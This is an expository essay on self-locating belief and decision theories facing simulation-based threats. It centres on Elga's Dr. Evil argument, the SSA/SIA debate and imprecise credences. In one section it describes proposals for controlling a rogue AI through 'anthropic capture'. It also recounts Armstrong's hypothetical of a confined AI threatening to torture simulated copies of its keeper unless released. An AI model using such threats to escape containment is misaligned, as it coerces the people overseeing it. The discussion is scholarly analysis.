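# Anthropic Reasoning and Decision Theories That Resist Simulation-Based Threats and Rewards

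## Threats and offers aimed at someone who may be a simulation

A simulation-based threat is a demand backed by harm to simulated copies of the person addressed, who cannot tell whether they are one of the copies. A simulation-based offer instead promises a reward that leaves the person addressed better off than if the proposer had done nothing. The proposer needs no power over the original, the person outside the simulation, but only over copies whose experience is indistinguishable from the original's. Philosophers reached such cases by studying self-locating belief, which is belief about who, where or when one is, as opposed to what the world is like. Writers on artificial intelligence reached them while looking for a way to restrain a machine that nobody could restrain by force. Whether a rational person should give in depends on how one ought to divide belief among the people one might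 be and how one ought to choose given that division, both of which are disputed.

### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

Adam Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004) presents the standard case. Dr. Evil is in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, about to launch a bomb that will destroy the Earth, when he receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force (PDF). The PDF has built a replica of the battlestation in its laboratory and put a duplicate of Dr. Evil, called Dup, inside. Dup's experiences match Dr. Evil's at every moment, so he is reading the same message. If Dup does what corresponds to deactivating the battlestation and surrendering within ten minutes, the PDF will treat him well. Otherwise it will torture him. The message doesn't address its reader by name, because the PDF wants neither reader to learn which one he is. Dr. Evil knows that the PDF never sends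 false or misleading messages, so he can rule out a bluff.

Dup has a body and stands in a stage set, unlike what most people picture as a simulation. This difference doesn't affect Elga's argument, which requires only that Dup cannot tell his situation from Dr. Evil's. *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks* (Saad, 2023) also counts systems that couple a biological subject to a virtual environment as simulations, alongside computer programs.

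Elga gives Dr. Evil two lines of reasoning. In the first, Dr. Evil observes that he and Dup are in the same subjective state, so he should be unsure which of them he is. If he is Dup and does not surrender, the PDF will torture him. His plans are not worth that risk, so he surrenders. In the second, which he might have gone through before any message came, he is certain that he is Dr. Evil and that nobody can breach the station. He does not care what happens to any duplicates the PDF makes, and he thinks he should stay certain of who he is even after it has made one. He grants that the duplicate would be equally certain and wrong, but he regards that as the duplicate's bad luck.

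Dr. Evil is selfish in both versions, so the threat gives him a reason to surrender only if he thinks that he may be the one tortured. The versions differ on whether learning of the duplicate should make him less confident that he is the man on the moon.

Elga thinks it should, even though Dr. Evil remembers growing up as a young evil mastermind and people are normally right to trust their memories. Elga compares him with O'Leary, a man who spends the night locked in the trunk of his car. O'Leary knows that he will wake briefly at one o'clock and again at two, and that by two he will have forgotten the first waking. When he wakes and remembers no earlier waking, he can't work out which time it is, because he would remember none in either case. Dr. Evil's childhood memories likewise can't help him work out whether he is Dr. Evil or Dup, because Dup has them too. He can still trust them as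 a record of what happened to Dr. Evil, but he can no longer conclude from them that it happened to him.

### Why this differs from ordinary doubt about the world

Someone may object that philosophers have always been able to invent scenarios in which we are deceived. You might be a brain in a vat, for example, and the world you seem to see might not exist. People don't make major concessions because of that possibility, so it is fair to ask why Dr. Evil should take his own case more seriously and surrender his battlestation.

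Elga answers that the two doubts concern different things. If nothing exists except one deluded brain, nearly everything you believe about the world is false. You may not be able to refute that hypothesis, but it is reasonable to give it a very low credence (degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1). Dr. Evil's doubt contradicts none of his beliefs about the world. He already accepts that there is a station on the moon and a replica in a laboratory, and that each contains a man reading a message. He can keep all these beliefs and still not know which man he is. Presuming that the world is normal does not help him, because the world is the same whichever man he is.

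Elga repeats a story Hartry Field used to tell about a maintenance man who dusts a row of brains in vats. The man notices that the program feeding them their experiences is labeled "maintenance man dusts brains in vats". This gives him a reason the rest of us lack to wonder whether he is a brain in a vat himself. Elga calls it absurd to give equal credence to all predicaments that feel alike, since that would mean treating being a lone deluded brain and living an ordinary life as equally likely. His indifference principle covers only predicaments within the same world, and it would have Dr. Evil divide his credence evenly between being himself and being Dup.

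The contrast is sharp because Elga stipulates that Dr. Evil is certain Dup exists. Most threats would come from someone whose word could be doubted. A recipient who only half believes that any copies exist has to consider whether they do, as well as whether he is one of them, so ordinary scepticism again gives him some reason to discount the threat.

### What the threat is worth

Elga gives no numbers for this choice, but some make it easier to follow. Suppose Dr. Evil values carrying out the plan at 10, surrendering at 0, and being tortured at −100. Being treated well after surrendering is also worth 0 to Dup.

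| | The reader is the original | The reader is the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on with the plan | 10 | −100 |
| Surrender | 0 | 0 |

Every entry in the bottom row is the same because the reader gains nothing by giving in, whether he is the original or the copy. The copy's entry for carrying on is minus 100 rather than minus 90 because Dup's launch button isn't connected to anything, so he is tortured without carrying out the plan.

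Write *p* for the reader's credence that he is the copy. If he cares only about what happens to himself, and looks only at what his act will bring about, then carrying on is worth

10 × (1 − *p*) − 100 × *p* = 10 − 110*p*,

and surrender is worth 0. The two are equal when *p* is 1/11, or about 9 per cent. Above that he should surrender. With an even split of credence between himself and Dup, carrying on is worth minus 45, so the decision is not close. At a credence of 1 in 100 it is worth 8.9, and he should launch.

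In general, the break-even credence is *G*/(*G* + *H*), where *G* is what the original gains by refusing and *H* is what the copy loses by refusing. The threatener can make refusal less attractive without getting any nearer to the moon. Raising the torture from 100 to 1,000 lowers the break-even credence from 1/11 to 1/101, and asking for a smaller concession also lowers it. If credence follows the number of people one might be, making more copies raises *p*.

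### Effects, evidence and policies

The calculation assumes causal decision theory (CDT), which many philosophers accept and many reject. CDT tells an agent to choose the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. The original's decision has no causal effect on Dup, and Dup's has none on the moon, so under CDT the reader need only consider what his act would do in each position and weight the results by his credence that he is in that position.

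Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act that would be the best news, counting everything correlated with it. Two men in exactly the same state will presumably do the same thing, so if the reader refuses, he learns that the other man refuses too. This doesn't change the calculation for a purely selfish reader with a settled credence. But if he cares about both men, his refusal indicates that one gets 10 and the other gets minus 100, for a total of minus 90.

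A third family of rules evaluates policies or procedures instead of single acts. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), the agent picks the policy that looks best given the beliefs it held before the situation arose, then follows it. Under functional decision theory (FDT), the agent chooses as if its choice sets the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. For Dr. Evil, this would mean choosing as if his decision determined what he does, what Dup does, and what the PDF expected when it considered whether to build Dup.

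In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take a closed box alone or take it along with an open box containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it foresaw that the agent would leave the open one. A follower of CDT takes both boxes, since the money is already in place or it is not, while followers of EDT, UDT and FDT take only the closed box. Separating EDT from the policy-based rules requires a case in which the agent has already learned something that the best policy would have it disregard, and Dr. Evil's message may be such a case. A follower of EDT updates on the message before choosing, while a follower of UDT acts on the policy that was best before the message arrived.

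This makes Dr. Evil's defiant speech look more reasonable. He makes it before the message arrives, when he knows who he is, and at that time a policy of ignoring all such messages might serve him well. If the PDF would build a duplicate only of someone it expected to yield, it would never contact a man with that policy, and he would keep his 10. The speech still looks weak as an account of what he should believe after reading the message, for the reasons Elga gives. One can therefore agree with Elga about belief and still deny that Dr. Evil should surrender. Elga separates what Dr. Evil ought to believe from how beliefs and values should guide action, and nearly all his argument concerns belief.

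### Where the idea came from

Elga was already presenting his paper in 2001. In 2003 Nick Bostrom published *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?*, which raised a similar doubt without any duplicate or demand. Bostrom argued that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilisations at our stage survive until they can run detailed simulations of people like their ancestors, almost none of the survivors run many of them, or almost everyone with experiences like ours is in a simulation. Let *f* be the fraction of civilisations that reach the necessary stage, and *N* the average number of such simulations that each of those civilisations runs. If a simulation contains about as many people as the history it imitates, the simulated share of all these people is *fN*/(*fN* + 1). If one civilisation in a hundred reaches that stage and each runs a thousand simulations on average, the share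 is 10/11. The share can be small only if *fN* is small, which corresponds to the first two possibilities. Bostrom did not say which of the three holds, but anyone who accepts the third has grounds to doubt that they live in base reality, the world that no one is simulating.

The argument assumes that simulated people would have experiences, since otherwise the reader could not be one of them. Saad estimates a chance of about 60 per cent that large-scale simulations with conscious minds will become feasible if technological progress does not halt in the next century. Saad also lists making threats among the uses that could make such simulations catastrophic.

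In 2007, Rolf Nelson described what he called the AI Deterrence Problem on the blog that includes his *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007). The problem is how to persuade a rogue AI to let you live when you have no power over it. Nelson suggested convincing the AI that it might be in a simulation run by a powerful friend of yours, who would reward kindness and punish cruelty.

In one version, Alice and Bob each offer to build an AI that will look after people. Alice would succeed and Bob would mistakenly build a machine that cares only about its own reward signal, but no one can tell beforehand which of them would fail. A coin toss decides who builds. Before the toss, Alice announces that if she wins, her AI will run a copy of the machine Bob would have built, feed it the observations it would have had in Bob's world, and shut it off unless it leaves people alive with reasonable autonomy. Bob's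 machine cannot tell whether Bob won or Alice did. Nelson sets the reward it expects from seizing the world without regard for people at 1, and from seizing the world but sparing them at 0.999. Since defiance in a simulation brings it nothing, it should spare them if its credence that it is in Alice's simulation is above 0.001. The same formula gave a threshold of 1/11 for Dr. Evil, whose sacrifice in complying was far larger.

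Nelson thought the scheme had a small but not negligible chance of working, and he listed ways a machine might be immune to it. The machine might destroy the world before considering the question. Its makers, sure that their own world was real, might have programmed it to take as an axiom that its world was not a simulation. It might have a goal of never letting anyone manipulate it by reward or punishment, even when giving in would serve its other goals. Or, if it followed something like EDT, it might make a great many copies of itself. He also conceded that neither he nor his readers would ever be persuaded by such an argument. When he found Elga's paper that December, he guessed that Elga, if honest, would also refuse to surrender, but admitted that no one could test the guess.

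That concession deserves some weight. People who find no fault in the reasoning but still would not act on it may be failing to take a strange conclusion seriously. They may also be responding to something the break-even calculation leaves out, such as the advantage of being known as someone who does not give in to threats.

In 2010 Stuart Armstrong described a case in which a confined AI tells its keeper that it is running many conscious copies of the keeper, all having this same conversation, and will torture them unless the keeper lets it out. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) applies the term "anthropic capture" to influencing an AI through its belief that it may be in a simulation whose makers will reward it.

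A recent proposal of this kind, *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026), puts forward "Simulation Theology" as an engineered worldview for AI agents, in response to evidence that current models lie and scheme. If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, takes the opposite view. Its page *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?* reports that AI researchers often suggest training a system in a series of ever larger simulations, so that it never feels sure of having reached the real world. The page replies that a capable system would know, because the real world is large and detailed enough to explain how the system came to exist, and no training environment is. This seems a good objection to a crude imitation. It has less force against Nelson's version, in which the copy receives exactly what the original would have observed and so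 has no discrepancy to find, although somebody must then be able to compute those observations. The page also objects, more broadly, that even an AI that took hidden simulators seriously would have no particular reason to think they want it to treat humans well.

### What a decider has to settle

Someone who receives such a message, whether Dr. Evil or a machine, faces five questions, and the answer to each affects how much the later ones matter.

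1. Am I the copy? With one duplicate certain to exist, Elga's answer is a credence of one half, far above 1/11. If the copies may not exist, or if the threatener claims to have made a billion of them, the answer depends on further principles about self-locating belief.

2. How much does that case matter? A credence of one half does not oblige anyone to give the two cases equal weight in a decision. The original's choice settles whether the Earth survives, while the copy's choice settles only what happens in a laboratory. A reader who cares about more than his own comfort may let the original's position count for more.

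3. Which rule do I use? The reader can consider the effects of his act, or what the act is evidence of, or the policy that he would have wanted to have before the message came.

4. Is this a threat? The break-even sum cannot tell him. Suppose that the PDF had promised Dup a reward worth 100 for surrendering, and nothing either way if he refused. Surrender would then be worth 100*p* and refusal 10 × (1 − *p*), and the two are again equal at 1/11. Yet many people who would refuse on principle to pay a blackmailer would happily take a bribe of the same size, and some recent schemes, David Matolcsi's among them, would have humans promise rewards to simulated AIs in exchange for mercy. A principled refusal of threats needs some way to tell the two apart.

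5. Who else might be simulating me? Dr. Evil could have prepared for the PDF by filling his station with hundreds of brains in vats, all in his own subjective state and all facing torture if they ever surrendered. On reading the message he would then think himself most likely one of those brains, and hold out. The PDF could answer with thousands of brains under the opposite rule, and Dr. Evil with millions. Elga accepts that his principle has this consequence, and says it makes him uncomfortable that the fate of the Earth should depend on such a race.

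## How likely it is that you are the copy when copies certainly exist

Dr. Evil is certain that exactly one copy exists, so he divides his credence between two men. With 10 to gain and 100 to lose by refusing, he should refuse if his credence that he is Dup is below 1/11 and surrender if it is above. Elga says that it should be one half and offers a proof. Most of his critics attack the proof, but refuting it wouldn't show that the credence should be below 1/11, and some of these critics think that Dr. Evil should surrender anyway.

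### Elga's principle

A possible world is a complete way for things to be. It settles how many battlestations there are and who sits in each, but not which of those people you are. Centred worlds specify this too. Each consists of a possible world, an individual in it, and a time, and represents the most specific predicament a person could be in. Elga calls two centred worlds similar if they share the same possible world and their individuals, at those times, are in states that feel exactly alike, down to their apparent memories. His principle, INDIFFERENCE, is that similar centred worlds deserve equal credence.

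Without the first condition, this would be the claim that Elga rejects as absurd, that all predicaments that feel alike deserve equal credence.

Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, noticed a loophole in the wording of Elga's INDIFFERENCE. A centred world specifies every fact, including the exact half-life of a newly discovered element. Someone who knows only that the half-life is between one and two nanoseconds gives every exact value a credence of zero. She therefore gives every centred world the same credence, zero, and complies with INDIFFERENCE whatever she thinks about who or when she is. Dr. Evil could escape Elga's conclusion by hearing about such an element. Weatherson closes the loophole for Elga with a conditional version, on which your credence in each of two similar predicaments, conditional on being in one of them, should be one half. He then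 extends this to less specific descriptions, such as "I am Dup".

### The proof

Elga begins with a case called Duplication, which involves no threat. While a man named Al sleeps, researchers make a duplicate of him in duplicate surroundings. Both wake the next morning in states that feel exactly alike. Al knew the plan in advance, and now he wonders which of the two he is.

Elga then adds a coin toss, which gives him a known chance to reason from. In Toss and Duplication, the researchers toss a coin with a 10 per cent chance of landing heads and make the duplicate whichever way it lands. Since the outcome doesn't affect the duplication, Al's credence that he is Al should be the same with or without the toss. On waking, Al has four possibilities to consider, and the letters stand for his credence in each.

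| | I am Al | I am the duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | *a* | *b* |
| Tails | *c* | *d* |

Elga makes three claims about these credences.

1. Al's credence in heads should be 10 per cent, because he knew the chance beforehand and has learned nothing about the result. So *a* + *b* = 0.1.
2. On the supposition that he is Al, it should still be 10 per cent, because the toss is irrelevant to who he is. So *a*/(*a* + *c*) = 0.1.
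3. On the supposition that either he is Al and the coin landed heads, or he is the duplicate and it landed tails, it should again be 10 per cent. So *a*/(*a* + *d*) = 0.1.

The fractions in claims 2 and 3 have the same numerator and the same value, so *c* = *d*. Tails has a total credence of 0.9, so *c* and *d* are each 0.45. Claim 2 then gives *a* = 0.05, and claim 1 gives *b* = 0.05. Al's credence that he is Al is *a* + *c* = 0.5, as INDIFFERENCE requires. Any other chance strictly between 0 and 1 would give the same result.

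Elga admits that claim 3 is controversial, and he defends it with another case, called Coma. The researchers toss the coin and duplicate Al as before, but they wake only Al if the coin lands heads and only the duplicate if it lands tails. Whoever wakes knows that either he is Al and the coin landed heads, or he is the duplicate and it landed tails, which is the supposition in claim 3. Elga argues that this man's credence in heads should still be 10 per cent, as it was the night before, because he has neither gained nor lost any information relevant to the toss.

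Elga argues that whoever wakes shouldn't conclude from his memories of being Al that the coin landed heads. Al had trouble getting to sleep because he knew he would probably end up in the coma. If trusting those memories were right, whoever woke should announce with relief that he had escaped the coma. But Al knew before the toss that this announcement would be false nine times in ten.

### Whether the third claim assumes the conclusion

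Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, accept the first two claims and say that Elga's defence of the third is circular. In their view, Al has both lost and gained relevant information overnight. He used to be sure that he was Al, and now he isn't. He has also learned that he is Al if and only if the coin landed heads, so any evidence about his identity is also evidence about how the coin landed.

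Let *q* be the credence that he is Al which he would have in Toss and Duplication, before he learns anything further. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising credences on new information, gives his credence in heads on waking in Coma as

0.1*q* / (0.1*q* + 0.9(1 − *q*)).

This equals 10 per cent only if *q* is one half, which is what Elga set out to prove. Any other value of *q* is equally coherent, and if Al works backwards from the Coma result, he gets back the *q* he started with.

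The formula also shows how far someone must depart from claim 3 before he can refuse the threat. In the table, Dr. Evil takes Al's place, and the last column uses the payoffs from Dr. Evil's choice.

| Credence that he is the original | Credence that he is the copy | Credence in heads on waking in Coma | Worth of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 10% | −45 |
| 3/4 | 1/4 | 25% | −17.5 |
| 10/11 | 1/11 | 53% | 0 |
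| 99/100 | 1/100 | 92% | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 10 |

To refuse, he must be willing to think, on waking in Coma, that a coin with a 10 per cent chance of heads probably landed heads. Elga mentions an intermediate view, which he credits to James Pryor, on which the setup only partly undermines Al's memories and his credence in heads should rise slightly above 10 per cent. That would not help Dr. Evil, because even a rise to 15 per cent corresponds to a credence of about 0.39 that he is Dup, more than four times the break-even point.

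In an email that Azhar and his co-authors summarise, Elga replied that the argument is not circular if one accepts claim 3 as an undefended premise, provided that it is plausible independently of INDIFFERENCE. They agree, but do not find it independently plausible. *Defeating Dr. Evil* does offer some support for it in the remark about the foreseeable sigh of relief, since it seems wrong to plan on a conclusion that will be false on nine mornings out of ten. But that count includes the duplicate's mistakes. Whenever Al himself wakes, the coin has landed heads, so he is never wrong to trust his memories. The remark works only for someone who already accepts that, on waking, he might be either man, even if he doesn't think the two equally likely. That possibility is already much of what a defiant Dr. Evil denies.

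So the proof will mostly persuade people who already find its conclusion attractive. That doesn't help Dr. Evil much, because Azhar and colleagues think dividing credence evenly is reasonable when nothing favours either hypothesis. They agree that he should surrender if his fear of torture outweighs the thrill of his plans.

Marcoci (2018), in *Monty Hall saves Dr. Evil*, objects that Elga's argument relies on the mistaken reasoning that recommends staying in the Monty Hall problem. A contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a prize. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens a different door with nothing behind it and offers a swap. Swapping wins two times in three, because the host's choice of door depended on where the prize was. Many people miss this and reason that the two closed doors are now equally likely, so they may as well stay. *Monty Hall drives a wedge between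 Judy Benjamin and the Sleeping Beauty* draws the general lesson that one should update on the fact that one learned a particular proposition, out of all those one might have learned, rather than on the proposition itself.

One way to apply the lesson to Coma is to ask how the man came to be awake. Someone was bound to wake, so that fact alone gives him no evidence. But the researchers had a 10 per cent chance of waking him if he is Al and a 90 per cent chance if he is the duplicate. Taking this into account gives him the formula above, and his credence in heads again depends on his starting credence. On this reading, the Monty Hall objection is a different way of showing the same gap. Marcoci had argued in a doctoral thesis, *Formal explorations in collective and individual rationality* (2017), that all the existing justifications of the restricted principle make this mistake. If so, no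 one has proved that Dr. Evil must divide his credence evenly, but he still needs a reason to favour being the original by more than ten to one.

### The case for an even split without a proof

*On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (2024) points out that the laws of probability do not imply INDIFFERENCE, so any defence of it has to rest on assumptions that seem plausible. Builes offers two in *Center Indifference and Skepticism*. Suppose two indistinguishable rooms each contain a duplicate of the same person. A credence of 0.281 that you are in the first room would be consistent, but only one half seems non-arbitrary. People also normally favour one hypothesis over another because it is simpler or explains more. Here both hypotheses about which room you are in describe the same world, with someone in each room, so neither can be the simpler theory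 of it.

Builes also points out that any uneven split creates an odd disagreement. If Dr. Evil is 99 per cent confident that he is the man on the moon, then Dup is 99 per cent confident of the same thing about himself. Each thinks the other is almost certainly the one facing torture, although they have the same evidence. This seems to me the better of the two considerations, because it raises the question of what Dr. Evil has to go on that Dup lacks.

 

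The Sleeping Beauty problem provides some further support. In it, a fair coin decides whether experimenters wake a woman once (heads) or twice (tails), erasing her memory in between. Elga uses an even split of credence between the two tails wakings to argue that her credence in heads on waking should be 1/3. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) reaches 1/3 by a separate derivation and treats the agreement as an argument for Elga's reasoning. The support is modest because many philosophers think the right answer is 1/2.

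Infinite cases count against the principle. If Dr. Evil makes infinitely many copies of a prisoner, an even split gives each one a credence of zero, and those zeros do not add up to the certainty that the prisoner is one of them. Builes is willing to give up the rule that they must add up, but also offers a version of the principle restricted to worlds with finitely many candidates. In a case from Weatherson, Dr. Evil rolls a die and tortures Odysseus on a six. On any other number he releases him, makes two duplicates, and rolls once for the pair, and he keeps releasing each group and doubling the number of prisoners until a six comes up. Each prisoner's chance of torture on the coming roll is 1/6. Yet whenever the game ends, Dr. Evil has tortured more than half of all the prisoners (one of one, two of three, four of seven), so an even split within each outcome suggests a credence above one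 half. Builes's restriction doesn't obviously handle this case, because the game is certain, or as good as certain, to end after finitely many rolls. Neither puzzle arises in Dr. Evil's own case, where the laboratory holds a single duplicate.

### Staying certain

Weatherson's objection about evidence would free Dr. Evil from the threat most completely. Elga assumes that two people whose experiences feel alike have the same evidence, which externalists about evidence deny. On Timothy Williamson's view, for instance, your evidence depends on what you know. If Dr. Evil knows that he is on the moon, that fact is part of his evidence and rules out his being Dup. His credence in being Dup is then 0, and refusing is worth the full 10.

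Builes replies that the principle does not need the assumption. It can require equal credence in predicaments in the same world that are compatible with your evidence, whatever evidence turns out to be. This saves the principle but not Elga's advice, because an externalist Dr. Evil can satisfy it while giving no credence to being Dup. The question is then whether Dr. Evil still knows where he is after a message he trusts tells him that a man with all his memories is in a laboratory. An externalist could well say that he no longer does. Weatherson does not rest his case on externalism, and concedes that assuming it against Elga would beg the question.

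The blog post *Indifference* gives a different argument for being certain that you are not the copy. It proposes equal credence only for possibilities that fit both your current evidence and your earlier beliefs equally well. Dr. Evil believed that he was on the moon before the message came, so unless he was already a sceptic he "should be unimpressed". The post also objects that Elga's principle would let a sceptic with enough skill and money win any argument by building brains in vats. But Dup has the same apparent past beliefs, so the proposed rule would lead him to ignore the threat and be tortured. In Coma, the rule would make whoever wakes certain that a coin had landed heads, even though heads was unlikely.

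### Favouring the original

Dr. Evil might instead assign a small probability to being the copy. *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability* (Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) examines a bias against being a deceived observer. Its main motivation comes from cosmology, where some theories predict vast numbers of Boltzmann brains, which form by chance and exist only for a moment, with random experiences. If most observers with your evidence were such brains, dividing your credence evenly among those observers would force you either to reject the theory or to think yourself massively deceived. The paper also notes that many explanations of why you may trust your own experience, such as that you could not inquire into anything otherwise, give you no reason to think that other people are undeceived.

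A discount factor measures the bias. With a factor of 0.1, a deceived observer gets a tenth of the credence of an undeceived one in the same world. If Dup counts as deceived, Dr. Evil's credence in being Dup is 0.1/1.1, or 1/11. He can refuse only if the factor is below *G*/*H*, where *G* is what he gains by refusing if he is not Dup and *H* is what he loses by refusing if he is. The PDF could overcome a factor of 0.05 by raising the severity of the torture from 100 to 1,000, because the factor would then have to be below 0.01 for him to refuse.

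However, Dup may not count as deceived in the relevant sense, since he lacks only the knowledge of which man he is. Dogramaci and colleagues leave "massively deceived" largely undefined. They also show that the bias distorts beliefs about chance by making an outcome less credible merely because it leads to a deceived observer. Suppose an undeceived observer lives on Monday, and a fair coin then decides whether Tuesday's only observer is deceived (heads) or undeceived (tails). If a Monday observer should regard the coin as fair, a factor of 0.1 gives heads a credence of 11/31, about 35 per cent, before any evidence about which observer one is.

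Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, would let Dr. Evil have any consistent credence that he is Dup. Adlam distinguishes this uncertainty from ordinary uncertainty, such as not knowing what time you woke up. A physical process determines when you wake, and your credence can reflect how that process works. No such process assigns a person to be either Dr. Evil or Dup, so Dr. Evil may pick 1/2 and surrender, or 1/100 and refuse. But Adlam also argues that in practical decisions such credences simply encode one's goals. If so, Dr. Evil must decide whose fate he cares about before he can use the break-even calculation to choose.

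### Having no precise credence

Weatherson's main objection is that INDIFFERENCE treats uncertainty as if it were risk. A roulette player faces risk because she doesn't know where the ball will land but has good reason to give each slot the same probability. In John Maynard Keynes's example of uncertainty, nobody in 1937 had good reason to assign any particular probability to a given price of copper twenty years later. Weatherson thinks that uncertainty is our default state and that we need evidence before we can assign a probability. Dr. Evil has no evidence about which man he is, so on this view he isn't justified in assigning a probability of one half to being the copy.

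Weatherson represents this state with a set of probability functions instead of a single one. A proposition has a range of credences, narrow if the uncertainty is slight and perhaps as wide as 0 to 1 if it is severe. Dr. Evil can still treat the two hypotheses alike by giving them the same range. Since the two credences add up to 1 in each function, that range must be symmetrical around one half, like 0.4 to 0.6 or 0.2 to 0.8. A range that includes 1/11 must therefore also include 10/11.

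This gives Weatherson a different account of Coma. He compares Al with Jane, who knows nothing about horses but knows that her neighbour Mack bets on a six-horse race by rolling a fair die. When she hears a party next door, she realises that Mack has won, and so that the die landed on two if and only if horse two won. Her credence that the die landed on two had been exactly 1/6, but it now becomes as vague as her credence that horse two won. Al's credence in heads can become vague in the same way once he learns that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al. If his credence in being Al ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, his credence in heads spreads from 10 per cent to a range of about 3 to 31 per cent. He has no reason to raise or lower his credence in heads, but Weatherson denies that this is a reason to leave it unchanged.

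What Dr. Evil may do with such a range depends on a further rule. Surrender is worth 0 throughout, while carrying on is worth 10 − 110*p*, where *p* is his credence that he is Dup. The main rules are these:

- E-admissibility, associated with Isaac Levi, permits an act if it is best according to at least one function in the set.
- Maximality forbids an act only if some other act is better according to every function.
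- Maximin requires the act whose lowest expected value is highest.
- Maximax requires the act whose highest expected value is highest.
- The Hurwicz rule takes a weighted average of each act's highest and lowest expected values.

| | *p* from 0.2 to 0.8 | *p* from 0.05 to 0.95 | *p* from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth of carrying on | −78 to −12 | −94.5 to 4.5 | −100 to 10 |
| E-admissibility | Surrender | Either | Either |
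| Maximality | Surrender | Either | Either |
| Maximin | Surrender | Surrender | Surrender |
| Maximax | Surrender | Carry on | Carry on |
| Hurwicz, equal weights | Surrender | Surrender | Surrender |

A moderately imprecise credence, such as the range from 0.2 to 0.8, does not help him, because every value in that range favours surrender. Maximin requires surrender for every range symmetrical about one half, since the top of such a range is never below one half. Under the Hurwicz rule with the full range from 0 to 1, he may refuse only if he puts at least 10/11 of the weight on the best case. E-admissibility and maximality allow him to refuse once the range extends below 1/11, but they also allow him to surrender.

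A large enough threat also removes that permission unless the range extends down to 0. If the PDF raises the torture to 1,000, the break-even point falls to 1/101, which is outside a range of 0.05 to 0.95. The full range from 0 to 1 avoids this problem, and Builes thinks it is also the least arbitrary choice for anyone who wants imprecision here, since nothing would favour 0.317 to 0.753 over 0.292 to 0.819. But with the full range, on the usual interpretation, Dr. Evil is not strictly more confident that 2 + 2 = 4 than that he is Dup, because one function in the set makes him certain of both.

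Builes also lists Elga among the philosophers who have argued against imprecise credences. A common argument against them uses a pair of bets. Suppose someone offers Dr. Evil a bet that wins 15 if he is Dup and loses 10 if he is not, and then a second bet with the outcomes reversed. Together the bets pay 5 whether or not he is Dup. With the full range, E-admissibility and maximality let him decline each bet considered alone, so he can pass up a certain gain without breaking either rule. A defender can answer that he should plan for both bets together, but he can do that only if he knows the second one is coming.

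## How likely it is when the copies may not exist

Elga's Philosophy Defense Force never lies, but another threatener might. Suppose a stranger sends Dr. Evil a message saying that 999 copies of him are reading the same words and that every copy who refuses to surrender will be tortured. Dr. Evil thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the stranger has made these copies. Otherwise the message is a bluff, and he is its only reader. The stranger would send the message in either case, so its arrival is not evidence for either possibility.

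Let *p* now be the prior chance that the copies exist (0.01), *N* their number (999), and *C* Dr. Evil's credence that he is one of them. The payoffs are the same as before, so refusing is worth 10 − 110*C*, and he should surrender if *C* is above 1/11, or about 0.091.

One answer is that *C* can't exceed 1 per cent, because he can't be a copy unless there are copies. Another is that anybody reading the message is probably one of the thousand, because a real threat would have a thousand readers and a bluff only one. Both answers have defenders, and they lead to opposite decisions.

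### Two ways of counting

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were drawn at random from the observers in a chosen reference class who exist in the actual world. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you favour a possible world in proportion to the number of observers in it who could be you. *A Stranger Priority* (Carlsmith, 2022) states both as rules for revising a prior. For each possible world, let *n* be the number of observers who have exactly your evidence, and *r* the number of observers in the reference class.

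- Under SIA, multiply the prior probability of each world by *n*.
- Under SSA, multiply it by *n*/*r*.

We then rescale the results to add up to 1, and divide each world's share evenly among its *n* observers, as Elga's INDIFFERENCE requires.

Suppose first that the reference class contains only Dr. Evil and his copies. Everyone in the class has the same evidence, so *n*/*r* is 1 whether the threat is real or a bluff, and SSA leaves the prior alone. The real threat keeps its 1 per cent, of which the copies get 999 parts in 1,000:

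*C* = *pN*/(*N* + 1) = 0.00999.

Under SIA, the bluff has a weight of 0.99 × 1 and the real threat has a weight of 0.01 × 1,000, or 10. The total is 10.99, of which the copies account for 9.99:

*C* = *pN*/(1 + *pN*) = 9.99/10.99 = 0.909.

This has the same form as Bostrom's formula for the simulated share of all people, because it compares the expected number of copies with the one original.

| | He is the original and there are no copies | He is the original and copies exist | He is a copy | Worth of refusing |
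|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSA, narrow class | 0.99 | 0.00001 | 0.00999 | 8.9 |
| SIA | 0.0901 | 0.0009 | 0.909 | −90 |

A follower of SSA with this narrow class refuses and a follower of SIA surrenders, though they agree about the stranger, the torture and the value of the plan. Under SIA, Dr. Evil may refuse only if *pN* is below *G*/*H*, the original's gain from refusing divided by the copy's loss. Here that means a prior below about 1 in 10,000, so his evidence of a bluff would have to be about a hundred times stronger.

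The follower of SSA has less protection than the table suggests. The stranger can make him surrender by threatening a torture of only 1,000, because his credence of 0.00999 is just above the break-even point for that threat, 1/101 (about 0.00990).

### Who belongs in the reference class

Nothing in SSA says that the class must contain only Dr. Evil and his copies. It could contain everyone who works on the moon, or all human beings, or all conscious creatures. Suppose that it includes *M* other observers, who exist whether or not the copies do and who know that they are not Dr. Evil. If the message is a bluff, he is one of *M* + 1 observers. If the threat is real, the readers of the message are *N* + 1 out of *M* + *N* + 1. The odds that the threat is real are then

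*p*/(1 − *p*) × (*N* + 1) × (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 1).

When *M* is 0, the last two factors cancel, and the odds equal the prior odds. As *M* grows, the final fraction approaches 1, and the odds approach *p*(*N* + 1)/(1 − *p*), which are the odds under SIA. In a class of billions, a member is very unlikely to be in Dr. Evil's position if there is only one such position, and nearly a thousand times more likely if there are a thousand.

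| Other observers in the class | Credence that he is a copy | Worth of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 8.9 |
| 10 | 0.099 | −0.9 |
| 100 | 0.48 | −43 |
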